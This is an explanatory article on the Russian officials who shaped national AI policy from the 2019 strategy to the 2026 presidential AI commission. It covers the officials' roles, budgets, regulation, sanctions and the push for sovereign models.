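# Russian government officials responsible for AI policy, 2019 to 2026

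## 2019: the national strategy and the officials who inherited it

Russia's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) is based on the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030, which Vladimir Putin approved by decree in October 2019. Besides Putin, the officials most involved in carrying it out have been deputy prime ministers Dmitry Chernyshenko and Dmitry Grigorenko, economic development minister Maxim Reshetnikov, digital development minister Maksut Shadaev, and deputy economic development minister Oksana Tarasenko. Only Tarasenko already held her post when Putin signed the decree. The other four joined the government in January 2020 and inherited a plan that a state-owned bank had drafted and other ministers had overseen until Putin signed it.

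### The division of authority

Under Russia's constitution, the president is not part of the government, but he appoints the prime minister with the consent of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, and can dismiss the whole government at any time. The prime minister signs the government's resolutions and orders, which must not contradict the president's decrees. In AI policy, this means that Putin sets the aims and many of the deadlines, and the government has to find the money and the means to meet them.

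The Presidential Administration, Putin's staff in the Kremlin, is separate from the government and answers to him rather than to the prime minister. It prepares his decrees and the lists of instructions he issues after meetings and speeches, and it checks whether ministers have done as he asked.

Each deputy prime minister supervises a field that usually covers several ministries, which write the detailed rules and run the programmes. AI has never fallen entirely under one ministry. In 2019 the Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (the Digital Ministry) oversaw the broad national programme called Digital Economy, while the Ministry of Economic Development (the Economy Ministry) was in charge of the AI project within it, as the Economy Ministry's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out.

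### From Putin's remark to Sberbank's draft

On 1 September 2017, in a "science lesson" for the start of the school year, Putin told students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world" (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). The line was at least partly a warning, though people usually quote it as a statement of ambition. In the same talk Putin spoke of threats that are hard to predict, and AIwire's *Putin* (2017) quotes him as adding that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly.

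No civilian strategy followed for two years. The Ministry of Defence published a ten-point plan in March 2018, but it was a military document, with state bodies in the lead and little about private companies. Putin ordered a national strategy on 27 February 2019. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, wrote that March that several state organisations were racing to meet his 15 June deadline.

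They missed it, but on 30 May Putin described what he wanted at School 21, a Moscow training centre for programmers that the state and Sberbank had set up together, according to Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019). He repeated that a monopolist in AI would rule the world, and this time he concluded that Russia must secure "technological sovereignty" in AI for its economy and its "security and defense capability", as the state news agency TASS put it in *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*. He wanted flexible laws, quickly, and special regimes for private investors. He also said that the state had to protect public security and people's rights, and that "we have something to work on here, as well". Interfax's *Russia should set up special regimes for AI investment* reports that remark after his points about investment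 and legal barriers. Maxim Akimov, then a deputy prime minister, told the meeting that a federal project on AI might cost 90 billion roubles (about $1.3 billion) over six years, according to TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019).

By then the drafting had gone to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is majority state-owned. *Sneak Preview* (Bendett, 2019) reports that Putin ordered the bank in May to combine the competing ideas, and that it sent him a draft that summer. The two big internet companies, Yandex and Mail.ru, reportedly contributed, as did the oil company Gazprom Neft. The Economy Ministry nonetheless lists the "formulation and approval" of the strategy among its own completed tasks for 2019. That may be formally correct, but the independent accounts all give Sberbank the main role.

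There were reasons to choose a bank. Sberbank had been investing in AI for its own business for years, and its head, German Gref, was a former economy minister close to Putin. The alternatives were weak. *Russia’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2021) notes that Yandex had been in open conflict with the Kremlin, and that the defence conglomerate Rostec bid to plan several other technologies but not AI. The paper also raises the possibility that some officials wanted to keep the military and the security services from controlling AI investment.

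Sberbank also wrote the AI "roadmap", a separate spending plan for the technology, in which more than a fifth of the investment was to go into the bank's own operations. Petrella and colleagues think the bank would probably have made these investments anyway. Analysts disagree about the roles of business and the state in the strategy. Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) calls the strategy "largely corporate", driven by commercial firms, whereas Nocetti's *The Outsider* (2020) describes a strategy centred on the state, with private business in a secondary role. These views are closer than they look, because Sberbank, which did most of the work, was mainly state-owned.

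The text Putin signed omits two proposals from Sberbank's draft. One was for rules dividing liability for damage between the owners of AI systems, their developers and the suppliers of data. The other was for at least half of Russian schools to use AI to tailor teaching to each child. Gref told state television in June that first place in the world was out of reach for now but that a place in the top five was realistic, according to TASS's *Russia may rank among top 5 leaders in Artificial Intellect sphere* (2019).

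### Decree No. 490

On 10 October 2019, President Putin signed the decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*. It consists of three short orders, with the national strategy attached as a 59-paragraph appendix.

The strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognition, including learning by itself and finding answers without a preset algorithm, and that can produce results on specific tasks at least comparable to a person's. The set includes software, data processing and the underlying infrastructure. The strategy separately defines "strong" or general AI, which could solve many kinds of problems and adapt to new conditions as people do. Creating it is a stated aim of Russian basic research.

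The strategy's overall goals are a better quality of life, national security and the rule of law, and a competitive economy with "leading positions the world over" in AI. Under these goals, it sets targets for two dates.

| Area | By 2024 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A significant rise in articles, citations, registered inventions and applied solutions | No separate target |
| Software | Russian open-source AI libraries in wide use around the world | Russian developers among the leaders of the global market |
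| Data | Datasets on public platforms, open to Russian organisations | Enough published data for all urgent tasks |
| Hardware | New data centres; Russian microprocessors equal to foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency | Those processors in wide use at home and abroad |
| People | Significantly more specialists | World-class courses and no shortage of specialists |
| Law | The legal conditions that the strategy needs | A flexible system of regulation that guarantees public safety and stimulates development |

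Hardly any of this is measurable as written, and Putin left it to the government to set the numbers. The microprocessor target for 2024 is the most concrete but also looks the least realistic, since Petrella and colleagues describe Russia's electronics industry as small and focused on military production, and the country as reliant on foreign chips for AI. Several analysts have attributed figures to the decree that are not in its text. Petrella and colleagues cite a rise in Russia's share of the world AI market from 0.2 percent to 1.8 percent by 2024, and Nocetti cites an increase in the AI budget to $6.1 billion.

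Officials had already drafted some figures. That same month, Tarasenko presented an expert panel with slides titled *Искусственный интеллект* ("Artificial Intelligence") (Tarasenko, 2019), which show yearly sales of Russian AI products growing from 2.1 billion roubles in 2018 to 80.1 billion in 2024, patent applications from 245 to 1,000 a year, and new university-trained specialists from 500 to 2,500 a year.

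The strategy has seven principles that everyone carrying it out must observe. The first is the protection of human rights and liberties, including the right to work. The second is security, which rules out using AI to deliberately harm people or organisations and requires those involved to prevent and minimise the risks of harmful side effects. The third is transparency, which means people should be able to understand how an AI system reaches its results. The remaining four are technological sovereignty, close ties between research and industry, thrift, and competition between Russian firms.

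These commitments are broad, and the decree names no regulator for AI and sets no penalties. The strategy warns that "excessive regulation" could significantly slow the technology down. Most of the legal measures it lists would make things easier for developers through access to data, simplified testing, and experimental legal regimes, which temporarily exempt companies from specific rules so that they can try something out. The strategy foresees letting AI systems make some decisions, including in the work of public authorities, but not decisions that might infringe people's rights and legitimate interests. It addresses longer-term dangers in a single sentence, which acknowledges that solving the problem of general AI could have negative as well as positive consequences because of the social and technological changes that would come with it.

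The strategy also omits military uses. CSET (2019), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, called this a significant omission, given how much the Russian armed forces were investing in robotics and unmanned systems. A month after signing the decree, Putin said at AI Journey, Sberbank's yearly conference, that the country's defence capabilities were among the things that depended on success in AI, TASS reported. It is safer to read the strategy as the civilian half of Russian policy than as evidence that the military half was unimportant.

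President Putin gave the government until 15 December 2019 to amend the Digital Economy programme and approve a federal project on AI. It also had to set aside money in every budget from 2020 to 2030 and report to him on progress each year. Its action plan had to include performance indicators, numerical targets for 2024 and 2030, and a description of the risks. An existing government commission on digital development would coordinate the work, and a new association would represent business and science. Sberbank, Yandex and others formed that association in November 2019. The strategy was to be revised every three years based on results, but Putin did not amend it until February 2024.

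### The change of government in January 2020

Dmitry Medvedev was prime minister when Putin signed the decree. Akimov supervised the digital economy as deputy prime minister, Maxim Oreshkin was economy minister and Konstantin Noskov was digital minister. An organisation chart in Tarasenko's slides shows Oreshkin and Gref jointly heading a planned subcommittee on AI, so the head of the bank that had drafted the strategy would also help direct its execution. The government set up the subcommittee on 23 November.

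Less than two months later, on 15 January 2020, Medvedev's government resigned after Putin's annual address to parliament. Putin appointed the head of the tax service, Mikhail Mishustin, as prime minister, and the new cabinet took office on 21 January. Akimov, Oreshkin and Noskov all lost their posts. Oreshkin, a former banker and deputy finance minister, became an aide to Putin in the Kremlin. He returned to AI policy in 2026 as co-chair of a presidential commission.

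Chernyshenko, the new deputy prime minister for communications, tourism, sport and culture, was a businessman who had run the organising committee of the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi and then the media company Gazprom-Media. His responsibilities included digital development, which covered AI.

Grigorenko joined the tax service as a specialist in 2000 and rose to become one of Mishustin's deputies there. In January 2020 he became deputy prime minister and chief of the government staff. The post put him at the centre of the cabinet's daily business, but it did not include the lead on AI until 2024.

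Reshetnikov came to the Ministry of Economic Development from the Perm region in the Urals, where he was governor, and had earlier run economic policy for the city of Moscow. He also replaced Oreshkin as co-chair of the AI subcommittee with Gref. The ministry's page naming him as co-chair is dated 4 December 2019, when he was still a governor, so the ministry must have updated it later.

Shadaev, the new digital minister, had been a vice-president of the state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom and, before that, information technology minister in the government of the region around Moscow.

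Tarasenko, whose October slides list her as deputy minister of economic development, still held the post in 2020. She told a conference that year that Russia's late start had been useful. "We weren't the first," she said, so Russia "had a chance to explore best practices", according to the investment portal Invest in Regions. She was the only member of the group who could explain to the newcomers what their predecessors had intended. Much of it remained to be done. The deadline for the federal project had passed without an approved text, and the action plan with its numerical targets was still on the ministry's list for 2020.

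## 2020 to early 2024: the Economy Ministry leads under Chernyshenko

In December 2019, shortly before new officials took office in January 2020, the Medvedev government was moving responsibility for AI from the Digital Ministry to the Economy Ministry, where Tarasenko took charge of it. She said officials had at first seen AI as one digital technology among several, but its importance to the economy had "led to the necessity to change the body responsible", according to Interfax's *Russian Econ Ministry creating artificial intelligence dept*.

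Under the new cabinet, Chernyshenko supervised AI policy and Reshetnikov's ministry ran it day to day. Shadaev's ministry kept the wider Digital Economy programme, which supplied much of the money, and was responsible for data and the state's online services. RUSSOFT, a software association, reported that Chernyshenko also told Shadaev's ministry to build a register of ready-made AI systems for federal agencies.

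### The federal AI project

The government carried out the strategy mainly through the federal AI project. The project's passport, the official document that sets its managers, targets and budget, names Chernyshenko as supervisor and Tarasenko as head. A government commission approved the passport on 27 August 2020, more than eight months after Putin's deadline, and the project began on 1 January 2021.

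CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021) reports that Tarasenko blamed the pandemic, which had slowed the search for funding. In *Искусственно раздутый интеллект* ("Artificially Inflated Intelligence", 2020), a source told the newspaper Kommersant that the main obstacle was disagreement among federal agencies over the text. By then the planned budget had fallen sharply. The first two rows below are Kommersant's figures, and the last comes from *National strategy*, a page on Russia's national AI portal.

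| Plan | Total, billion roubles | From the federal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 125 | 89.7 |
| 13 August 2020 | 27.7 | 22.4 |
| 27 August 2020 (approved passport) | 36.3 | 29.4 |
| Late 2024 (national AI portal) | 29.2 | 24.1 |

Another of Kommersant's sources denied that this was a cut, saying that the smaller sum covered only the core of the project and that other agencies would pay for the rest from their own digital budgets. That is plausible, since the passport gives AI tasks to many agencies, but it makes the full cost of the policy hard to trace. Actual spending on AI is also hard to determine, because KORUS Consulting's *"Цифровая экономика" в декабре 2024 г. добрала 35% недостающих расходов* (2025) gives a figure only for the whole Digital Economy programme. It puts 2024 spending at 145.7 billion roubles, or 99.7 percent of the plan, with about a third spent in December.

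Most of the project's obligations fell on the state. Half of all federal agencies had to include AI in their digital plans in 2021, and all of them had to from 2022. The customs service, for example, had to increase the types of goods it could identify with AI from two to twelve by 2024. Chernyshenko said in February 2021 that every key agency had an official responsible for its digital progress and that the government would review the results often. Enforcement therefore depended mainly on pressure from the government's leadership.

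Companies dealt with the project mostly by applying for grants. The largest scheme, worth about 10 billion roubles, paid for trials of AI in industry through the Skolkovo Foundation, a state-backed technology fund, with businesses covering nearly half the cost. Skolkovo gave the money to the organisation that would use the system, not its developer. It turned away foreign companies and checked whether the user and developer had ties to each other. Kirill Kayem, a Skolkovo vice-president, compared the procedure to "the circles of hell" and said it kept out "grant-eaters" who live on public support, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Vyacheslav Fedulov*.

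Safety received little money of its own. The passport set aside 85 million roubles in 2021–23 for the Academy of Cryptography to study the security of AI in state information systems. Over the same three years, the ministry planned to spend about 231 million roubles on a publicity campaign to raise public confidence in AI, according to the Russian Ministry of Economic Development's *Draft Resolutions have been Prepared Concerning the Allocation of 16.5 Billion Rubles* (2021). This comparison slightly understates the funding for safety, because the project's research centres were also supposed to work on trustworthy AI and ethics.

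### The research centres

Chernyshenko announced a competition for these centres, which opened on 15 July 2021 with 5.4 billion roubles on offer. The government's Analytical Center ran it, and the 14 eligible fields included tools for analysing and verifying AI systems, according to Skoltech's *Russian Government Announces Competitive Selection of AI Research Centers* (2021). A commission chose six winners: Skoltech, HSE University, ITMO University, Innopolis University, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) and the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming (Skoltech, 2023).

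Under the ministry's draft rules, each centre had to recruit at least one industrial partner, take on five graduate students and publish more each year, from one paper at a leading conference in 2021 to six in 2024. In 2023, according to ITMO University, Reshetnikov said the six centres had attracted 2.5 billion roubles of private investment, and he promised a second competition by the end of the year.

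Russian researchers published 165 AI articles in top-quartile journals in 2024 against a target of 90, according to the science ministry's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения* ("AI publications exceeded the target in 2024"). Ninety articles a year is a modest target for a whole country, and exceeding it by so much suggests that the ministries set it too low.

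### Tarasenko's view of regulation, and her successors

Three deputy ministers handled AI in about three years. Tarasenko, a deputy minister since at least March 2019, took on AI that December and still headed the federal project in February 2021. Later in 2021 another deputy minister, Vladislav Fedulov, was presenting the project to the press. He wanted "solutions that will immediately be used by businesses", not "a pile of papers". Fedulov had been responsible for digital transformation since April 2020 and left at his own request in April 2022, according to Interfax's *PM dismisses Deputy Econ Minister Vladislav Fedulov at his request* (2022). Maxim Kolesnikov became a deputy minister that June, and his portfolio came to include the department that had managed the AI project, according to Interfax's *Russian PM promotes Maxim Kolesnikov to first deputy economy minister* (2024).

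Of the three, Tarasenko explained her thinking on regulation most fully. In a late 2020 TASS interview, *Top economic official says global expertise to aid in AI rollout*, she disagreed with the interviewer's suggestion that a lack of rules gave developers more freedom. She said outdated rules on personal data, for example, kept companies from using information that they could safely have anonymised. Her ministry was preparing a schedule of about 80 laws and regulations to 2024, most of them meant to remove such obstacles. Parliament did not pass a law on anonymised data until August 2024, and that law put Shadaev's ministry in charge of collecting the data.

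She put the burden of proof on people who wanted to restrict AI. She told the news site CNews in February 2021 that the state could not set "red lines" for AI before anyone had shown that a use was dangerous, CNA reported. Researchers should look into any concerns, and the state should limit or ban a use only if they confirmed the risk. This approach works reasonably well for harms that show up in small trials, but less well for harms that are rare, delayed or visible only once a system is in wide use, because the evidence comes after people have already been harmed.

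Tarasenko also said that the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI came closest to Russia's approach. The two approaches diverged in April 2021, when the Commission proposed a binding law that would ban some uses of AI and make developers of high-risk systems meet requirements before selling them.

### Experimental legal regimes

Two laws of 2020 put the preference for trials into practice. The first, of 24 April, set up a five-year experiment in Moscow from that July, allowing companies on a city register to use anonymised personal data to develop AI. The second, of 31 July, allowed similar trials across the country in fields such as medicine, transport and agriculture.

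Under the second law, a company sends the Economy Ministry a draft programme that lists the rules it wants lifted, where, and for how long, up to a maximum of three years. The ministry consults the security service (FSB) and the relevant ministries, and the government then decides. The central bank leads on financial services. A participant that breaks the conditions can lose its exemption.

The truck maker KAMAZ used a regime of this kind for self-driving lorries. Ordinary traffic rules assume that a driver is at the wheel, so in October 2022 the government approved separate rules for highly automated vehicles, limited to the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg. KAMAZ lorries began carrying freight there in June 2023, with an engineer still in the cab who could take over. Parliament did not require insurance against harm caused by AI in these experiments until July 2024.

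### The regulation concept and the ethics code

On 19 August 2020 the government approved a concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024, by order No. 2129-r. Under the concept, officials who write rules were to encourage the technology in general and restrict uses that carry an objectively high risk of harm to people, society or the state. It also recommended self-regulation and ethical codes. Federal agencies had to follow the concept, but it placed no duties on companies.

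Some fields already had binding rules. The strictest covered medical software and put every program that used AI in a high-risk class, whatever the program did. In February 2021 Tatiana Kusayko, a member of the upper house of parliament, proposed dropping this rule because it slowed development, CNA reported.

The AI Alliance, an association that Sberbank, Yandex and others had formed in 2019, drew up the ethics code with the Analytical Center and the Economy Ministry. The first companies signed it at a forum in Moscow on 26 October 2021. Sberbank had published its own AI principles earlier that year.

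The code covers only civilian AI. Signatories agree to put people's interests first, assess risks, tell users when they are dealing with an AI system, and keep humans responsible for its effects. Under the code, developers should also work together to identify the threats from "strong" or general AI, and the state would control the use of such systems. This goes further than the 2019 strategy, which has a single cautious sentence on general AI. But joining is voluntary, and each signatory appoints its own ethics officer. A company that breaks the code may damage its reputation, but it faces no fine and no regulator can stop its product.

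### Where the ministers stood

None of the senior officials argued in these years for a general law to restrict AI. Chernyshenko talked mostly about adoption. Interfax's *AI implementation in Russia's economy to bring 1-trln-ruble effect in coming years* (2022) reported in November 2022 that he expected AI to add 1 trillion roubles to the economy within a couple of years. In May 2024, as a candidate for another term as deputy prime minister, he said the effect had already passed that amount. TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln* reported that he wanted a "regulatory paradise" for Russian developers along with "safe mass implementation". He did not explain how the trillion was calculated, so it is more a political claim than a measurement.

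Reshetnikov was interested in research and its use by industry. In July 2023 he praised the six centres and called for a new framework to support basic research and spread AI across the country. Shadaev was less prominent in the debate over AI rules, and his best-known interventions of the period were about keeping programmers in Russia. The officials differed mostly in emphasis. Tarasenko was the most specific, since she named a condition under which the state should ban something.

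Lawyers outside the government described the outcome similarly. Daneliya and Kurbanov's *Development of AI regulations in Russia* reports a view among experts that Russia did not immediately need comprehensive regulation and could concentrate on ethical and technical standards.

### Sanctions, chips and emigration

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 damaged the AI policy more than any dispute over rules. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia, and Nvidia, whose processors most AI developers rely on, stopped selling there. In April the United States imposed full blocking sanctions on Sberbank, which had drafted the AI strategy. In August it added the Skolkovo Foundation, which handed out the strategy's largest grants, and Skoltech, one of its six research centres.

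Shadaev told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT workers, roughly a tenth of the industry's staff, were abroad, and that most of them still worked for Russian companies. The government had offered IT workers deferral from conscription and cheap mortgages, and exempted many of them from the mobilisation of September 2022. Those measures covered the whole IT sector, and Shadaev's figure does not show how many of the people who left were AI researchers.

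In December 2022 the Economy Ministry approved a new version of the AI roadmap, the spending plan that Sberbank had first written in 2019. State funding fell from 56.8 billion roubles to 24.6 billion, and expected funding from other sources fell from 334 billion to 111 billion, although the new plan ran to 2030 and the old one only to 2024. Russian Life's *No Money, No AI* (2023) gives these figures, citing Kommersant. bne IntelliNews' *Russia to slash AI development support* (2023), which also relies on Kommersant, describes a cut of more than tenfold, but the figures in Russian Life imply a total cut of about two-thirds. The ministry told Kommersant that it had used the revision to identify AI products that Russia now had to develop for itself.

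Putin had asked in 2019 for Russia to take leading positions in AI, but by 2025 the consultancy Kesarev was describing the country's approach as "catch-up development". Its *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025) connects this to sanctions, export controls and a sharp drop in venture investment since February 2022.

### Putin's 2023 speech and the amended strategy

The release of the American chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 led the Kremlin to start worrying about foreign generative AI, which produces text or images on request. At the AI Journey conference on 24 November 2023, Putin said that some Western search engines and generative models worked selectively and ignored or even cancelled Russian culture. He called the dominance of such foreign systems in Russia unacceptable and dangerous, but argued that banning AI was impossible because development would continue elsewhere. He proposed more Russian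 research on generative AI and large language models, much more computing power, and a new version of the national strategy.

In 2017 and 2019 Putin had warned mainly that a monopoly in AI would give its holder power over other countries. Now he was also worried about the answers Russians would get from the models. This gave the state a reason to pay for Russian models even if foreign ones were better, and later shaped the rules on domestic models in the 2026 AI law.

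Putin signed the amending decree, No. 124, on 15 February 2024. i-Free Group's *Collective Intelligence*, a short summary of an article in Forbes Russia, picks out more funding, the new attention to generative AI and revised targets for adoption. The main differences from the 2019 text are these:

| Subject | 2019 text | Text after February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | No shortage by 2030 | At least 15,500 graduates a year by 2030, up from about 3,000 in 2022 |
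| Computing power | New data centres and competitive Russian processors | Supercomputers with at least 1 exaflop in total by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022 |
| Business spending on AI | No figure | At least 850 billion roubles in 2030, up from 123 billion in 2022 |
| Public trust | No figure | 80 percent of citizens by 2030, up from 55 percent in 2022 |
| Generative models | No mention | Definitions of large generative and foundation models, and support for developing them |
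| Safety | A general principle of security and a sentence on general AI | A definition of "trusted" AI that rules out harm to people, and regulation in proportion to risk |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The target required computing capacity to grow nearly fourteenfold in eight years, when Russia could no longer freely buy the chips. The numerical targets make the strategy easier to judge than the 2019 version. But the target for trust is odd, because people may have good reasons to distrust a particular system, and a publicity campaign can raise trust without making anything safer.

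The amended strategy's safety language was also more detailed than in 2019 and closer to the risk-based approach of the 2020 concept. But the strategy still named no AI regulator and set no penalties, so a developer whose system did not meet the definition of trusted AI would face consequences only if another law applied.

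## 2024 to 2026: Grigorenko takes over and the Kremlin creates a commission

Putin began a new term on 7 May 2024, less than three months after amending the strategy. He kept Mishustin as prime minister, and Mishustin redistributed the cabinet's work, moving responsibility for AI adoption from Chernyshenko to Grigorenko. Grigorenko held it until he left the government in October 2026, when Chernyshenko took it back.

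### The May 2024 reshuffle

Most ministers kept their posts, including Reshetnikov and Shadaev. The Moscow Times' *Reshuffle 2024* (2024) calls the removal of Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu the one real shock. Andrei Belousov, an economist, replaced him and later joined the AI commission.

The State Duma approved Grigorenko as deputy prime minister on 13 May. He remained head of the government staff, kept responsibility for finance and state supervision, and took on digital development, communications and anti-monopoly policy, according to Interfax's *State Duma approves Grigorenko as Russian deputy PM* (2024). This gave him more leverage over ministries than Chernyshenko had had, because he ran the cabinet's daily business as well as pressing ministries to use AI.

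Under the division of duties that the government published on 20 May, Chernyshenko continued to oversee support for AI research and development, the training of AI specialists, and higher education and science. He also took on schools, vocational education and youth policy (Interfax, *Russian PM divides duties between his deputies*, 2024). Grigorenko was responsible for getting ministries and companies to use AI. That August, when Mishustin assigned responsibility for the president's national development goals, Grigorenko's share included digital transformation and AI (Aksyutina, *Ministries overseeing national development goals’ achievement have been determined in Russia*, 2024).

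The division of responsibility between the two ministries was less clear. Reshetnikov's Economy Ministry had run the federal AI project, while Shadaev's Digital Ministry handled the state's data and online services. Shadaev now had two supervisors because Chernyshenko kept responsibility for mass communications and the media. Both ministers later sat on the two main national AI bodies, but neither headed one. The bodies created in 2025 and 2026 were mostly meant to coordinate the many agencies involved in AI.

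### From a centre to a commission

The first attempt was modest, as the new body's main tasks did not involve giving orders. In June 2025 the government decided to set up an AI development centre, with Grigorenko coordinating its work. According to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025), its main tasks were to identify AI systems that worked and copy them elsewhere, to advise on methods, and to align the efforts of the state, business and the regions.

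At the AI Journey conference on 19 November 2025, Putin called for a headquarters to run the whole field, because the centre lacked the administrative weight to do it. He followed this with a list of instructions on 3 January 2026 and signed a decree creating the AI commission on 26 February.

Grigorenko co-chaired the commission for the government and Maxim Oreshkin for the Kremlin. Oreshkin, the former economy minister, had become deputy head of the Presidential Administration. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* lists other members, including Belousov, FSB director Alexander Bortnikov, Reshetnikov, Shadaev, finance minister Anton Siluanov and presidential aide Alexey Dyumin. German Gref of Sberbank and Tigran Khudaverdyan of Yandex represented business.

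The biggest change from the earlier arrangements is the involvement of security officials. The 2019 strategy left out military uses, and the economy minister and a banker led the body that oversaw it. By the end of 2025, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025), Putin was discussing AI for national security and defence with the permanent members of his Security Council and addressing Belousov on the subject. Two months later Belousov was on the commission with the civilian ministers.

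The commission's main task is to coordinate federal agencies, the central bank, regional authorities and other organisations that develop or use AI. The decree also requires it to analyse "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinate measures to "neutralize" them, in Meduza's translation. No earlier Russian AI body had such a broad remit on risk. However, the decree does not specify which risks it means, and the wording could cover foreign espionage or sabotage as easily as accidents with Russian systems.

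On 6 March, Mishustin approved the membership of a government subcommittee on AI, headed by Grigorenko. The law firm KKMP, in *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026), describes it as an internal headquarters that does mostly practical work. The subcommittee chooses priority areas for AI, develops criteria for what counts as a Russian model, and plans data centres and state support. Its members include the ministers of industry, education, agriculture, health, energy and science, as well as Reshetnikov and Shadaev. KKMP's list has no company executives, so Gref and Khudaverdyan have seats only on the presidential commission.

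The third level is regional. The February decree ordered every regional leader to set up a similar commission by 1 June 2026, to coordinate AI locally and send proposals to Moscow. Officials had begun to prepare on 6 February at a meeting of the "data economy" commission of the State Council, an advisory body that brings regional governors together with the president. Moscow region governor Andrei Vorobyov, who chairs that commission, said the commission's job was to propose successful practices for others to copy, according to IIS (2026), an institute that took part. Grigorenko told the same meeting that AI could not spread across the country without the regions, according to Business Magazine's *Russian regions to increase exchange of AI implementation experience* (2026).

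### Who can instruct whom

The decree gives the commission a coordinating role, but binding orders still come from Putin, Mishustin and his deputies, and regional leaders within their own regions.

The defence minister and the FSB director answer directly to the president, so a deputy prime minister cannot order them to share data or adopt a common standard. They had only representatives on Grigorenko's subcommittee, but they sit on the presidential commission in person, alongside a senior Kremlin official who can take a dispute to Putin. The centre could not offer that, which is probably the main practical reason for having a presidential body. The central bank is independent by law, so the commission can only seek its cooperation.

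The commission first met on 15 May 2026, eleven weeks after the decree. According to the Kremlin's account, members discussed how to promote Russian AI abroad, reviewed progress on the national implementation plan and took "practical decisions", which the Kremlin did not specify. The account does not mention risks or threats, though members may have discussed them in private. The second meeting was planned for June but took place on 15 July. Photographs in the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) show Siluanov, Shadaev, Gref and Tatyana Kim, who heads the online marketplace Wildberries, among those present.

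### Putin's case for sovereignty

In 2023 Putin objected that foreign models gave Russians a selective view of their own culture. In November 2025 he broadened the argument, saying that Russia could not allow itself to depend critically on foreign systems. He presented this as a matter of the state's independence as well as its technology and values.

He also said the national implementation plan would be the main way to create demand for Russian models. NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* quotes him as saying it would "create an entire market" for generative AI. His goal for 2030 was to have products based on generative AI in all key industries, and assistants and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in most management and production processes. He asked officials to remove the legal and administrative barriers to "sovereign domestic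 technologies" as soon as possible.

On 10 April 2026 Putin called officials and the heads of leading technology companies to the Kremlin. He told them that AI, digital platforms and autonomous systems were creating a new model of development, and that a country's competitiveness and technological independence depended on it, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026). He asked for Russian foundation models that were "globally competitive" and had "a maximal level of sovereignty". By sovereignty he meant that Russian companies should carry out the full cycle of development, so that Russian engineers could control all of a model's parameters, as TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models* reports. He said Russia could "guarantee security and defense capabilities" only with its own language models, and that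 it was one of the few countries with the expertise to build them, TASS reported.

Security is the strongest part of the argument. A government that runs its ministries or army on another country's model risks hidden flaws and loss of access, a concern that many governments outside Russia share. But Putin's two requirements conflict. A company that builds everything itself gives up the free foreign models its competitors can start from, which Putin noted developers often use as "open solutions". A state-created market for domestic models also reduces the pressure to make them as good as foreign ones. Putin's definition covers who builds and controls the model, but not the chips it runs on. The 2026 AI law later made the distinction between fully Russian models and those with foreign components a legal one.

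### Competitiveness and chips

The economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a July commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that politics keeps Russia out of the race. He writes that new technology tends to weaken established elites. Where a small circle holds all the power and courts do not protect property, that circle can block or seize a successful company, so entrepreneurs stop trying or leave. He gives the example of Iran, where technology companies sheltered by sanctions boomed in the 2010s until members of the elite expropriated them.

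For Russia, Kiselev points to research spending, which has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010, and to the social media company VK, whose shares lost more than 80 percent of their value in five years despite state support and little competition. He describes Russian AI projects such as Sberbank's GigaChat as niche products made for the domestic market, and above all for the state. The most successful companies with Russian roots now operate outside Russia. Nebius, which Yandex founder Arkady Volozh set up in the Netherlands, has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could win such a deal, because of sanctions and because foreign clients would not accept Russian agencies having access to their data.

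Kiselev's general claim that concentrated power is enough to cause stagnation in AI goes too far. China also concentrates power in a small circle, yet he names DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as one of the forces transforming the world economy. His comparison of the size of the Russian, Chinese and American stock markets is also dated, since it uses figures from 2020. His narrower points are more convincing. Russia has lost specialists, foreign customers and investors, and China has a far larger domestic market and its own AI chip makers to fall back on.

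Chips are the most concrete weakness. In 2023, the year after Nvidia left the Russian market, Gref said that graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, were the hardest hardware to replace. Russian buyers have found ways around export controls. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped more than 1,000 Dell servers to Russia between April and August, of a type built around high-end Nvidia or AMD chips. Such shipments show that Russian developers still wanted foreign hardware two years after the embargo began. Buying through intermediaries is slow and expensive, and another government can close the route.

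Officials answer mainly with examples of how AI is being used. According to the Kremlin's account of the May meeting, the commission's members said that products from Sberbank and Yandex are among the best in the world. The account gives no ranking or test result, and both companies have a representative on the commission. By contrast, Tatarstan's digital ministry states that Russia came only 30th in a global index of AI maturity in 2025. The figure appears on the ministry's page about an AI development programme for 2026–2030, which the regional digital minister, Ilya Nachvin, presented at a briefing in April 2026 (Tatarstan's Ministry of Digitalization's *Ilya Nachvin discusses the launch of a large-scale AI development programme* (2026)).

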